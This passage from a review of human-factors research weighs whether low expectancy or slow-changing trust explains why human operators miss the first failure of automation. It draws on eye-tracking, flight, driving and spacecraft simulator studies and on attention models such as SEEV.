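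Neither of them is necessarily making a mistake. If each correction has the same fixed chance of failing, the one who counts is right to change her estimate so little, since one bad trial in 201 is weak evidence. If automation can break and stay broken, recent trials should count for more, because an operator who averages over the whole record will hardly notice when a good system has become a bad one. Lee and See similarly distinguish acute failures, such as a maintenance fault that someone repairs, from chronic ones, such as a software bug.

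So trust can change slowly without any bias, which makes the account more plausible, since a long clean record may be enough. But the inertia that Lee and Moray found is weaker than a long record would produce. Under Gao and Lee's equation with s at 0.5, a single trial that brought an operator's belief to zero would cut her trust from 100% to 50%, a far bigger drop than for either of the two operators above. The comparison is rough because trust ratings aren't estimates of reliability. Trust in the plant changed more slowly than it would for a person who remembers only the last trial, but faster than for one who gives the whole record equal weight.

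Other findings fit the account better. Lee and See cite Fox and Boehm-Davis, who found that trust holds up better when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and improves. There is also evidence that people keep using automation after it fails. *Lessons lost nothing can go wrong automation induced complacency* (2021) describes experiments by Riley in which students sorted characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on target. They could leave the sorting to automation, and the share who did so didn't fall after the automation failed. In Riley's follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout its failure.

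Only 35% of the students used the automation under normal conditions and 50% under high workload, so their use of it had less room to fall. The pilots are a better example of people who keep using failing automation. However, they may have noticed the failure and kept using the automation because doing the sorting themselves would have taken too much attention. If so, they didn't miss the failure, and their continued use isn't evidence that their trust was slow to change.

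### How slow trust could cause the first miss

Trust inertia is a slow response to evidence of error, but before the first failure there has been no error. The operator in the engine example trusts the automation because it has worked every time, and until the failure her trust is justified. Inertia can therefore explain the miss only if it acts during the failure, between the first odd reading and the deadline.

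Suppose that after a run of 200 clean corrections, she looks at the gauge three times in the thirty seconds. Her starting odds that the automation has failed are 1 to 201. The readings are independent evidence, and each is 20 times more likely if the automation has failed than if it hasn't. If she gives the readings their full weight, her estimate of the chance of failure rises to 9%, then 67%, then 98%, and she takes over in time. An operator with trust inertia might give each reading half its weight, so that it multiplies the odds by the square root of 20, or about 4.5. Her estimate rises to 2%, then 9%, then 31%. She would need a fourth look to pass 50%, and the thirty seconds would be over by then.

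These numbers are invented, and successive readings of one needle are not really independent. But they show that one operator can catch the failure before the deadline while another, with the same record, starting belief and looks at the needle, misses it even after seeing the high reading three times.

In Lee and See's model, trust can affect both which information people select and how they interpret it, so the engine operator may discount what she sees. Drawing on the psychologist Ellen Berscheid's work on automatic processing, they argue that people fit new behaviour into old categories, sometimes without being aware of it. Heavy demands on attention make this more likely, and the operator is giving most of hers to the tracking task. Every earlier correction also began with a needle out of range, so for the first few seconds a failure looks like the start of another success. She has good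 reason to wait at first, but the trust-inertia account explains a missed failure only if she keeps waiting after the correction is overdue.

Explaining the reading away would also keep the evidence from lowering her trust. If she decides that the needle is only fluctuating, she won't think she has seen a failure.

The plant experiments can't show whether this happens, because participants rated their trust only once per trial. If trust changed smoothly and closed half the gap to its new level in four minutes, it would close only about 8% of the gap in thirty seconds, which is much too slow to help the engine operator. But trust could also stay the same until someone realises that a pump is faulty, and then drop at once. A rating at the end of the trial would look the same in either case.

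In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which the students could check by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and graphs. They had learned to diagnose the faults without the aid, and the experimenters had warned them to check its diagnoses every time. After 5 or 20 consecutive correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Half the students had already seen it fail once, at the start of the session.

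Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and nine of them had never seen the aid fail. The click records show six of the eleven had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one, but four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen, and three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far below normal. Only one student knew about all the contradictory evidence and accepted the diagnosis anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason.

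That one student most clearly shows the behaviour the account describes. The three who remembered a normal nitrogen flow are harder to classify. Perhaps they saw the low value and read it as normal because they trusted the diagnosis, as Lee and See's argument would suggest. Or they may have checked without taking anything in, which Reichenbach and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing" and which low expectancy could also produce. The students answered after they had made their decision, so their answers can't show which happened. These were also commission errors, made after the system's master alarm had gone off and the aid had named a wrong cause, whereas a silent failure gives the operator no alarm and no diagnosis to defer to.

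The trust-inertia account extends the work cited here, none of which proposes that inertia causes first-failure misses in this way. Lee and Moray modelled how trust ratings change from trial to trial, and Gao and Lee modelled when people switch between automatic and manual control. Neither model predicts whether someone will detect a failure. Lee and See come closest, suggesting that a cycle of growing trust and less vigilant monitoring may explain why people with several tasks miss automation failures. They give Moray's theory of optimal monitoring as an alternative. In their cycle, misses happen because people who trust the automation monitor it less well, and Lee and See don't say that operators see the failure and explain it away.

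Researchers still use models of this type. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) fitted a similar trust equation, with thresholds for using the automation, to each of 16 people in a driving simulator. The automation never failed, so the results show how trust and use vary with road conditions, but not how people respond to a first failure.

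### Questions that divide the accounts

The expectancy and trust-inertia accounts make different predictions on four questions:

1. *Where were the operator's eyes?* If low expectancy is to blame, most operators who miss the failure should not have looked at the gauge in time, or should have glanced at it without registering the reading. If trust inertia is to blame, many should have looked, perhaps repeatedly, and should be able to say afterwards that the reading was high.

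2. *How fast does trust change after an error?* Trust that barely moves after an obvious failure would support the inertia account, although an operator who keeps a careful count would also change her mind very little. If trust falls sharply, inertia could still cause a first miss, but only by stopping operators from recognising the failure as one.

3. *Does trust decide where people look?* Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. If trust itself causes this, it could produce misses at the looking stage, and a record of where the eyes went would no longer separate the accounts. If people look less only because they expect fewer events, two operators with the same expectations should look equally often even when one trusts the automation more.

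4. *What happens when expectations change?* An experimenter can tell some operators that a failure is likely and leave their experience of the automation the same. The expectancy account predicts that they will look more and miss less. On the inertia account, extra looks should help much less, because operators would still explain away what they saw. A warning may reduce trust as well, so the experiment has to measure both trust and looking.

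## Where operators were looking when the first failure came

An eye tracker can show whether someone who missed a first failure had looked at the evidence in time. Few experimenters have used one this way, partly because each participant can have only one first failure. An experiment in which the automation fails many times yields far more data from the same number of people.

### Two errors in forty minutes

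*Near-Perfect Automation* (Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with conditions close to those of the engine example. The 73 participants supervised three automated search feeds for 40 minutes while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. The automation made only two errors, a silent miss and a false alarm. Just 34% of participants identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. Only the earlier error was strictly a first failure, but anyone who overlooked it still believed the automation had made no errors when the later one occurred.

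People who caught the failures spent longer looking at the central feed than people who didn't, and moved their eyes to it significantly more often. Those who caught the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern in the two minutes centred on it. (Eyes that go round three feeds in a fixed order make a simple pattern, and eyes that move among them less predictably make a more complex one.)

The people who missed the failures looked at the central feed less, as the expectancy account predicts. But a difference in average dwell time doesn't show that they had stopped looking. It could arise if half of them never looked at the feed and the other half looked as much as the people who caught the failures, or if they all looked but more briefly. To find out, an experimenter would need to check where each person looked while the failure was visible.

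The gap between 34% and 67% may also reflect a failure to look, since only the false alarm prompted participants to check. But the two errors may not have been equally easy to recognise, and a third of participants failed to identify the false alarm even when prompted.

Participants' trust rose if they didn't detect the failures and fell if they did. These changes came after the misses and so can't explain them. Someone who never saw a failure, or who saw one and explained it away, would have finished the session feeling they had more reason to trust the automation. Trust ratings would be more informative if ratings from before the failure predicted who missed it.

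### Gaze that follows detection

Another problem with measuring gaze in a window centred on the failure is that half of the window comes afterwards. Suppose two participants each spend 20% of their time looking at a feed until it goes wrong. One notices at once and spends half of the next minute looking at it, while the other carries on as before. Over the two minutes centred on the failure, the first averages 35% and the second 20%, but only because the first noticed the failure.

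An experimenter can avoid this by using only the gaze from before the event. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) did so in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve people watched a simplified autopilot display for about 90 minutes and judged each significant change the autopilot made. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and the researchers analysed the four seconds before each one, when the display showed only background fluctuations.

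After a long wait, participants responded more slowly to a change. Before the change, they had also been making fewer saccades (the rapid jumps between one fixation and the next) and holding each fixation slightly longer. The drop in saccades was small, about 10% from the shortest wait to the longest in the researchers' fitted model. The schedule kept the chance of a change in the next few seconds roughly constant, however long participants had waited. They therefore had no good reason to think a change was less likely after a long wait, though they may have thought so anyway.

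Time on task had different effects. As the session went on, participants blinked more often and for longer but made about as many saccades. This pattern may help separate fatigue from low expectancy, either of which could explain a late miss in the vigilance experiments. If an operator had been moving her eyes less but blinking as usual, fatigue would be a less likely explanation. However, the change in blinking doesn't necessarily mean worse monitoring, since participants responded no more slowly late in the session.

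Ficarella and colleagues also tried to predict from the eye movements whether each response would be slow or fast. Their best predictions were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A missed failure is a much more serious lapse than a slow response to a routine change, and it might follow a larger change in gaze. Still, the result suggests that a few seconds of eye movements reveal little about how ready a person is to respond.

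### Equal attention to unequal displays

If people look where they expect failures, they should look most at the least reliable display. Several of the same researchers tested this two years before the near-perfect automation study, in *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment*. The three displays were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, so the worst made errors six times as often as the best, but the 96 participants spread their attention about equally over all three throughout the experiment. They also did not become much better at catching failures on the less reliable displays, although a higher workload made them worse.

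This counts against a version of the expectancy account in which operators learn a separate failure rate for each display and divide their looks accordingly. It is less of a problem for the account of first failures, because all three displays failed often enough to teach participants that the automation was fallible. Going from no known failures to some may matter more than going from a 5% failure rate to 30%. If so, the experiment left out the most important comparison, between a display that has failed and one that never has.

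The researchers concluded that people who monitor several automated displays trust the system as a whole by default. But people who expected failures about equally from every display would look at the displays in the same way. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Lee's finding that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in the others. His participants could switch each controller on and off separately, which may have encouraged them to judge each one by its own performance.

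Part of the difficulty is that researchers often use gaze to measure trust. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* explains that they usually treat more frequent looks at the automation's work as a sign of less trust. Under that measure, anyone who neglects a gauge trusts the automation by definition, so the gaze data can't show whether trust or low expectancy caused the neglect.

Earlier work fits the idea that people with automation look less, but only indirectly. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they detected a particular conflict less well than they did with no aid, so professionals have the problem too. They may have searched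 the traffic less because they left the searching to the aid. But the detection rate would also fall if controllers saw the two aircraft converging and believed the aid instead.

Bagheri and Jamieson found that people monitored less efficiently when their automation was constantly reliable, which is closer to a measure of where people looked. But their score describes how someone divided attention over a session, so a person with a poor score may still have looked at the right gauge during the failure.

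### Students who opened every reading

In the spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, the click records show which readings each student opened before deciding on the aid's wrong diagnosis. In each of the four groups of 22 students, the number who accepted it was:

| Correct diagnoses before the wrong one | Aid had never failed | Aid had failed once before |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
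| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The aid's wrong diagnosis misled 20% of the students who had never seen it fail and 5% of those who had. This is good evidence of a first-failure effect, but the length of the clean run made no significant difference. By the uniform-prior formula, a student's estimate of the chance of failure should fall from 14% after five successes to 4.5% after twenty, so the students who had seen twenty should have been misled more often. If anything, they made fewer errors. Trust inertia doesn't easily explain this either, because trust rose over the first fifteen diagnoses or so, and a more trusting student should be more likely to defer. But the difference between the two groups was only three students, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of the longer run.

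The students who had never seen a failure checked almost as thoroughly as those who had. In the longer sessions, while the aid was still right, they opened 92.0% of the readings they needed, compared with 97.4% for the others, a statistically significant difference. Both groups took about the same time to decide. Even a small omission can matter here, because some faults look alike until the operator compares two readings, and someone who opens only one may find nothing wrong.

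The students' checking also did not follow their trust over time. An early failure sharply lowered their trust, which then recovered slowly while the aid gave correct diagnoses, without reaching the level of the group that had seen no failure. Their checking stayed nearly perfect throughout. If they had been checking only because they distrusted the aid, they should have checked less as their trust returned. They seem to have learned that the aid could be wrong, and to have kept checking for that reason even as they trusted it more. Alternatively, opening every reading may simply have become a habit after a few rounds.

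If it had, clicks are a poor guide to attention. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis couldn't correctly recall what they had checked, compared with four of the five who had opened every reading and still accepted it. This suggests that the four who accepted it had opened the readings without taking them in. But a student who spots a contradiction has a reason to remember the numbers, whereas one who reads them properly and sees nothing odd may forget them within seconds.

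Similar cases occurred in earlier experiments with the same kind of task. According to Reichenbach and colleagues, between 20% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and up to half of those had called up all the information they needed to reject it. Some students may still have clicked to open a reading and then looked elsewhere, a possibility that an eye tracker could rule out.

### Eyes on the obstacle

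Some drivers have looked straight at a hazard and driven into it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments with 106 Volvo employees, who each supervised a car that steered itself and followed a lead car at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour without a collision risk, the lead car swerved to reveal a dummy car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane, about three seconds before the driver's car would hit it. Drivers could have glimpsed the obstacle from a curve about eleven seconds earlier.

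In two of the experiments, the automation did nothing to avoid the obstacle, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit it while looking at it. Some drivers got reminders whenever they looked away from the road for too long, and others had to keep their hands on the wheel as well. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, when required, their hands on the wheel, but didn't prevent the crashes. Neither did explicit instruction, which for some drivers included a class on the car's limitations a week before the drive.

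Low expectancy can't have kept these 21 drivers from looking at the obstacle, and all of them would count as having noticed it under N-SEEV. The researchers emphasise a mismatch between what drivers expected the car to do and what it did. They think keeping drivers engaged depends on drivers understanding the need to act, as well as looking at the threat.

That explanation doesn't require trust to be slow to change, although it sounds like misplaced trust. A driver could revise her belief exactly as Bayes' rule requires and still crash. Suppose she has three seconds to avoid an obstacle and needs a second and a half to steer clear. That leaves a second and a half to conclude that the car won't avoid it for her. At first, the absence of braking is weak evidence of a failure, because a car that was about to brake would look the same. By the time the evidence is strong, she may no longer be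 able to steer clear.

This defence is weaker for drivers who had learned in class that the car might not handle such an obstacle. They had good reason to act as soon as they saw it, so if they recognised it and waited, they trusted the automation too much. Some drivers may not have recognised it, though. The researchers coded gaze from video, which can show that a driver's eyes were pointed at a bag but not whether the driver understood that it was in the way.

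The obstacle wasn't the first failure for every driver, either. In one of the experiments, the car had drifted into the next lane about fifteen minutes earlier. Drivers who noticed the drift knew that the steering could go wrong, though they wouldn't necessarily have concluded that the car would ignore a rubbish bag.

A driving simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, separates looking from acting more clearly. (At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises.) Drivers began responding to hazards significantly later under automation than in manual driving, with less time left before a collision, but there was little sign that they first looked at the hazards later. The only significant difference in when they first looked involved a pedestrian who stayed off the road. The researchers suspected that this was a chance result,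 because drivers usually looked at the pedestrian before they could tell that he or she would stop, and automation had no such effect when the pedestrian stepped out.

Most of the delay must therefore have come after the first look. Drivers using automation may have been waiting for the car to respond. They may also have needed time to put their hands back on the wheel, unlike drivers who were already steering. Needing that time would delay even a driver who had no trust in the car.

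### Missing what is in plain view

People can also overlook an important event when there is no automation to trust. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues asked 60 non-pilots to land a simulated aircraft. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. When the researchers asked afterwards whether they had seen anything there, 42 didn't report the truck. *Inattentional blindness* is this failure to notice something clearly visible because attention is elsewhere.

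Among people who only monitored the automation, 85% missed the truck, compared with 75% of those who flew entirely by hand and 50% of those who steered while the automation controlled the speed. The people flying by hand had no automation to trust, so trust can't explain why three-quarters of them missed the truck. Without an eye tracker, we can't be certain that their gaze landed on it, but they were heading for that runway, and the truck appeared both in the view through the window and on the flight display.

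The questions alerted everyone to the runway, and the same people then landed again with a light aircraft crossing in front of them. The miss rate fell from 85% to 45% among people monitoring full automation, but only from 75% to 70% among those flying by hand. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that people monitoring the automation had spare attention and redirected it, and their ratings of mental demand and effort did rise. The operator in the engine example is also monitoring automation, but her tracking task keeps her about as busy as the people flying by hand, so she may miss an event even if she knows one might happen.

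In *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, Li, Li and Lyu (2025) used an eye tracker to count how often people look without noticing. For 50 minutes, 26 postgraduate students watched recorded air traffic, counted aircraft, and recorded the type of each warning. Each student was shown 189 warnings, each for ten seconds. All the students had first identified all 25 sample warnings correctly, so they knew what the warnings meant.

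The students failed to record 437 of nearly 5,000 warnings and recorded another 95 incorrectly. In 328 of these 532 errors (62%), the student never fixated the warning. In the other 204 (38%), the student fixated the warning but either didn't record it (109 errors, 20%) or apparently misinterpreted it and recorded it incorrectly (95 errors, 18%). The students were expecting frequent warnings, so the proportions may be different for a first failure.

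The students looked at the warnings they failed to record about as often, and for about as long, as those they recorded correctly. So how long an operator looks at a gauge may be a very poor indicator of whether they noticed the reading. But when students recorded a warning, they had typically looked at it sooner and their eyes had made larger jumps than when they missed one. The size of their right pupil, though not their left, also typically differed between recorded and missed warnings.

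Noticing a warning may again have caused some of these differences. A student who notices a warning has to make a large eye movement to look at the recording buttons. The researchers also stopped measuring when the student recorded the warning, but measured for the full ten seconds when the student didn't. A student who first looks at a warning after nine seconds has almost no time to record it, so some apparent failures to notice may have been late looks.

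### Telling inattention from deference

If the engine operator looks at a high oil temperature and does nothing, she may not have taken in the reading, or she may have taken it in and left the problem to the automation. Her eye movements could be the same in both cases. An experimenter could find out more by freezing the simulation a few seconds after she looks, hiding the gauges, and asking her what the temperature was and how likely she thinks it is that the automation has failed.

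If the operator can't say what the temperature was, she probably wasn't attending to it. If she knows that it was far too high and that the correction was overdue, but puts the chance of a failure at 5%, her belief has changed too little. If she puts the chance at 90% and hasn't touched the override, the problem is that she isn't acting on her belief. Asking her at once is also more useful than asking after the session, because she has less time to forget the reading.

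A recognition test is another option. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* combined such a test with eye tracking as an indirect measure of attention, on the reasoning that drivers should later recognise more of what they attended to. A recognition test alone wouldn't detect deference, since someone can remember a reading and still have believed the automation.

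Even an immediate answer would be ambiguous if trust affects how people perceive a reading, as it may have for the three students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow. A better test would pair a normal flow with a wrong diagnosis that implies an unusual one, such as a very high flow. Students who weren't paying attention should tend to report the usual value, while students whose trust had changed what they saw should tend to report a high one.

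What operators do before they intervene can also suggest whether they have noticed a problem. An operator who has noticed a high temperature and is waiting for the automation to correct it has a reason to keep checking the gauge, while one who hasn't noticed it doesn't. A driver who moves a foot over the brake without pressing it has probably seen the obstacle. Neither sign is conclusive, but researchers can observe both without interrupting the task.

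The main practical obstacle is the number of participants needed. Asking people about the automation suggests that something may be wrong, so an experimenter can ask each person only once before the first failure is over. At the rate in the spacecraft experiment, an experimenter would need 880 students to get fifty who opened all the evidence and then accepted the wrong diagnosis. Requiring people to type in each reading before they continue would make inattention much rarer, but it would also change the task. If they still accepted a wrong diagnosis after typing in a number that contradicted it, failing to look or notice would no longer be a plausible explanation.

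## How well attention models without trust predict the misses

Another way to weigh the two accounts is to simulate an operator with a model that leaves out trust. If the simulated operator misses about as many events as real people do, there may be little left for trust to explain. N-SEEV suits this test because it has only the four SEEV terms and a rule for noticing. Researchers have compared its predictions, and those of two later models that draw on it, with what people did when something unexpected happened.

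### Surprises in the flight simulator

For their test in 2009, Wickens and colleagues pooled miss rates from 25 experiments in realistic flight simulators. The unexpected events included a radio tower near the flight path, an aircraft on a runway that should have been clear, and a warning light on the instrument panel. In some experiments the event was a complete surprise, such as an obstacle on the last of a series of uneventful landings. In others it followed an earlier event, though not necessarily one of the same kind. Pilots missed 32% of the events overall, but the rate depended on where and when an event occurred:

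| Where the event appeared | First event | Later events |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 50% | 23% |
| Inside the cockpit | 41% | 41% |

Pilots missed the first event outside the window more than twice as often as later ones, as the expectancy account predicts, but for events inside the cockpit, being first made no difference to the miss rate. This surprised Wickens and colleagues, who suspected that the studies of first and later events differed in other ways that hid the effect. The result is a problem for the expectancy account because the gauges in the engine example are inside the cockpit.

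The comparison outside the window has a similar problem. Many of the pilots who faced a first event there were using a "highway in the sky", a display that draws the planned route as a tunnel and tends to keep pilots' eyes inside the cockpit. Pilots with the tunnel missed 55% of these first events, and pilots without it missed 33%. The overall miss rate was 50%, so about three-quarters of the first events must have occurred with the tunnel on. The tunnel was less common in the studies of later events. A fairer comparison might therefore be 33% for first events against 23% for later ones, a difference of about 10 percentage points instead of 27.

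Wickens and colleagues had also hoped to use accident reports, but in nearly all the relevant ones the pilots eventually noticed what was wrong, so they couldn't calculate a miss rate. Many simulator misses might likewise have become late detections if the trials had run longer.

### Setting expectancy by hand

In the simulated cockpit, a grey circle represented each event. Wickens and colleagues set its expectancy to 0 for a first event, meaning "truly surprising", and to 0.2 for a later one, meaning "somewhat surprising". They did not derive these values from the pilots' beliefs or from how often events had occurred.

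They ran the model for six conditions, arranged in three pairs. Its predicted miss rates correlated with the pilots' at r = .73. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7. But the model did much better on some pairs than on others. Wickens and colleagues report how steeply the observed rates rose with the predicted ones in each pair, and from those slopes we can work out roughly what difference the model predicted:

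| Comparison | Observed difference | Predicted difference |
|---|---|---|
| First or later event, outside the window | 27 points | 10 points |
| Inside or outside the cockpit, later events | 18 points | 11 points |
| With or without the tunnel, first events outside | 22 points | 23 points |

The model was most accurate about the effect of the tunnel, which competes for the pilot's visual attention, and least accurate about the effect of a first event. Wickens and colleagues offer two explanations for the error on first events. One is that uneven use of the tunnel inflated the observed difference. If the fairer figure is about 10 points, the model predicted it almost exactly. The other is that a first event may differ in kind from later ones, which a linear step from 0.2 to 0 would understate. They note that a nonlinear scale would have fitted better, but the modeller would have had to choose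 its shape by hand too.

The test was also easier than it sounds. Two of the three pairs share the 23% miss rate for later events outside the window, so the six conditions contain only five different observed rates. Wickens and colleagues picked the model's 7.5-second limit partly because it gave the best correlation with these same miss rates. They also chose to model large, reliable effects, which left out the comparison between first and later events inside the cockpit. The model would presumably have wrongly predicted more misses for the first event there too.

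A prediction made before anyone has the data would be more convincing. Wickens and colleagues made several for procedures that were still being planned. For example, they predicted that a lone pilot monitoring a special display for closely spaced parallel approaches would miss 58% of engine failure indications.

### What the fit leaves open

Many of the pooled events were not automation failures. No automation was responsible for keeping the runway clear, so a pilot who overlooked an aircraft on it was not relying on automation to do so. Surprise alone therefore seems able to raise the miss rate. The evidence is slightly less clear for pilots who were using the tunnel, since they may have assumed that a computed route would avoid obstacles. But pilots without the tunnel still missed a third of the first events outside the window.

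These results don't rule out trust as a cause of misses when automation does fail. SEEV adds its terms together, so only their total affects where the simulated eye goes. If the model had a fifth term, trust in the automation, that reduced looks at the automated display, a faultless run might leave the operator's expectancy at 0.2 but raise her trust enough to subtract 0.2 from the total. The simulated eye would then move exactly as it does when expectancy falls to 0, and the model would predict the same misses. A modeller could therefore relabel the hand-set number "trust" without changing the results. That label would be far-fetched for an aircraft on the runway but reasonable for an automated gauge.

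The part of the model that predicts looking has had better tests. *NT-SEEV* (Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, 2009) reports a correlation of .85 between the predicted and actual distribution of pilots' attention in a highly automated Boeing 747 simulator. *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces* (Steelman and McCarley, 2017) still lists the same four influences on where people look, and trust is not one of them. But the model can closely fit pilots' scanning in an automated cockpit whether low expectancy or trust keeps them from looking at a display.

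A model of this type can, however, provide a clue to the other role that trust might play. In N-SEEV, every timely look counts as noticing, so operators who look at a failure and explain it away should miss more failures than the model predicts.

### A robotic arm on the wrong path

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) found such a shortfall in an experiment with a robotic arm. Their 36 participants moved a simulated space station arm around obstacles, which they could see only through cameras. They did some of the work manually, some with an orange line showing the recommended path, and some with an autopilot that followed the line. More automation improved performance and lowered workload while it worked, but caused severe problems when it failed.

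*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes the failure. Participants practised for several hours with automation that never went wrong, then completed six more faultless trials. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, the path led into a table, and the warning that should have sounded near a hazard also failed. Under manual control, participants received the wrong coordinates; with guidance, the orange line was wrong; and with the autopilot, the arm followed the wrong line by itself.

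The researchers used SEEV to predict how long people would take to look at the display that showed the arm going astray. An autopilot moves the arm more smoothly than a person does, so the displays change less and attract fewer looks. The researchers also assumed that people expect failures less when the autopilot is in control. Both factors delay the predicted look at that display, and neither requires a separate term for trust.

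The predictions correlated with the results at r = .97, but that correlation is based on only three points, one for each degree of automation. When the automation failed, people with guidance did only slightly worse than people under manual control, so most of the correlation comes from how much worse people did with the autopilot. Many other models would have predicted that, including one in which people trust an autopilot more than a guidance line on a screen.

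A high correlation also doesn't mean that the model predicted the right number of misses. Suppose a model predicts collision rates of 10%, 20% and 40%, and the real rates are 30%, 50% and 90%. The correlation is a perfect 1, although people collide more than twice as often as predicted in every condition. Something similar happened with the robotic arm, where people did worse than the model predicted. Wickens's explanation was that people were looking without paying attention.

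That would be looking without noticing, which the previous section described in drivers and air traffic monitors. The shortfall would also fit operators who saw the arm going the wrong way but believed the automation had a reason for it. Steering the arm from three camera views is hard, so a more ordinary possibility is that some of the extra collisions had nothing to do with attention or trust. *MIDAS-FAST*, by Sebok, Wickens and colleagues, describes the correlation as being for the probability of detecting automation failures, but Wickens's plot shows collisions and near misses. Someone who noticed the error late, or noticed it in time but steered badly, would count as a failure in the plot.

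### When the decision aid disappeared

The process-control model, which Sebok, Wickens and Sargent describe in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses*, takes a simpler approach. It calculates a penalty for an automation failure by adding three equally weighted scores: how much of the work the automation does, how reliable it usually is, and whether the failure occurs without an alert. The higher the total, the longer the operator's tasks take after the failure.

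The model has no trust score, but reliability could easily stand in for one. Reliable automation gives operators less reason to expect a failure and more reason to trust the system, and the model would add the same penalty whether they missed the failure because of low expectation or trust.

In the experiment in *Visual Attention Allocation Between Robotic Arm and Environmental Process Control*, 56 participants operated a robotic arm while looking after a simulated spacecraft's environmental control system. A decision aid helped them diagnose and repair faults. At the end of the experiment, the aid unexpectedly gave no help with a fault. The researchers compared the model's predictions with participants' times in four conditions, with the aid present or missing and the arm task more or less demanding. The predictions correlated with the measured times at r = .99 for detecting the fault and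 r = .88 for repairing it.

A model can score well here by predicting little more than the unsurprising result that people take longer without the aid. In an invented example, the four repair times are 50 and 60 seconds with the aid, and 110 and 130 without it. A model that ignored the arm task and predicted one minute with the aid and two without would achieve a correlation of .97. Sebok and colleagues also write that the validation study gave them an opportunity to improve the model, so the published correlations may partly measure how well they adjusted it.

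One way to judge all these correlations is to ask how often unrelated numbers would produce a positive correlation at least as high. If the numbers come from normal distributions, the answers are:

| Model and outcome | Points | Correlation | Chance with unrelated numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-SEEV, missed events | 6 | .73 | 5% |
| Robotic arm, failures | 3 | .97 | 8% |
| Process control, detection time | 4 | .99 | 0.5% |
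| Process control, repair time | 4 | .88 | 6% |

The correlation of .97 for missed failures looks the most impressive, but it is the easiest to get by chance. Even a better-than-chance correlation would be weak evidence for a model, because the researchers already had good reasons to expect more trouble with a fuller autopilot or without a decision aid.

The process-control experiment is also a poor test of trust inertia because the aid gave no wrong diagnosis. Participants might have trusted it enough to wait for its help, but they had no chance to believe it despite contradictory evidence.

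### Models in which trust is learned

More recent work has made the boundary between attention and trust less clear. In *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025) built a simulated driver that learns by trial and error when to look at the road and when to look at a screen in the car. The driver loses points for leaving the lane and gains points for finding things on the screen. During a glance at the screen, the driver becomes less sure where the car is, until the risk makes it worth looking back at the road.

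With lane-centring assistance on, the risk grows more slowly, so the simulated driver takes longer glances at the screen. Jokinen and colleagues describe this greater tolerance of uncertainty as the driver's trust in the automation, but they did not add a trust setting to the model. The tolerance comes from experience of how little goes wrong while the driver looks away, which is close to the expectancy account of a faultless run.

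The model accounted for 89% of the variance in average glance duration across eight conditions of a laboratory experiment where people drove at two speeds and searched screens of different sizes. With the same settings, it captured how glances changed with lane assistance in data from more than 100 Mercedes test vehicles. This second test was harder than refitting the model to new data, but it measured ordinary glances. It doesn't show whether the simulated driver would miss the first failure of the lane-centring system as often as a person would.

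In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) model people deciding whether to rely on an automated assistant in a visual search task. They describe trust calibration as adjusting one's expectations of the automation's reliability and trustworthiness, which makes trust a form of expectancy. If trust is just an expectation of reliability, it makes little sense to ask whether trust or expectancy caused a miss. The question is meaningful only if trust can lag behind what a person believes, as in Gao and Lee's model, or can change how the person interprets a reading.

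### Adding a trust term

None of these tests compares a model that includes trust with the same model without it. One reason may be that researchers have usually modelled attention and trust separately. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) covers them under different headings and notes that there are few computational models of trust. Gao and Lee came closest by removing the lag in trust from their model, but they were predicting switches to manual control, not missed failures.

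Adding trust to the existing models and checking whether the correlation rises would not settle much, because the robotic-arm results consist of only three averages. A straight line relating predicted to observed failures already has two adjustable numbers, its slope and intercept. A trust term with its own weight would add a third, and three adjustable numbers can almost always fit three points perfectly. Any other variable would fit as well as trust, provided its average differed across the conditions in a way the original predictions did not already capture.

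Data on individuals would allow a real comparison of the attention model with and without trust. Each of the 36 participants who controlled the arm either hit something or didn't, and a researcher could have recorded how much each of them trusted the automation before the seventh trial and where they looked during it. The attention model would predict each person's chance of a collision only from where and when they looked. If more trusting people still collided more often than others who had looked at the same displays at the same times, the model would be missing something that trust might explain. The researcher would have to check that adding trust improved predictions for people whose data had not been used to set the trust weight, and 36 participants would probably be too few for that.

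## How fast trust changes after an error

If trust is slow to change, it should hardly change when the automation makes an obvious mistake. Lee and Moray could observe how trust responded to a fault only twice per participant, because their plant had two pump faults in 50 trials. Later researchers used automation that fails much more often and asked for a trust rating after every result.

### Forty recommendations and forty ratings

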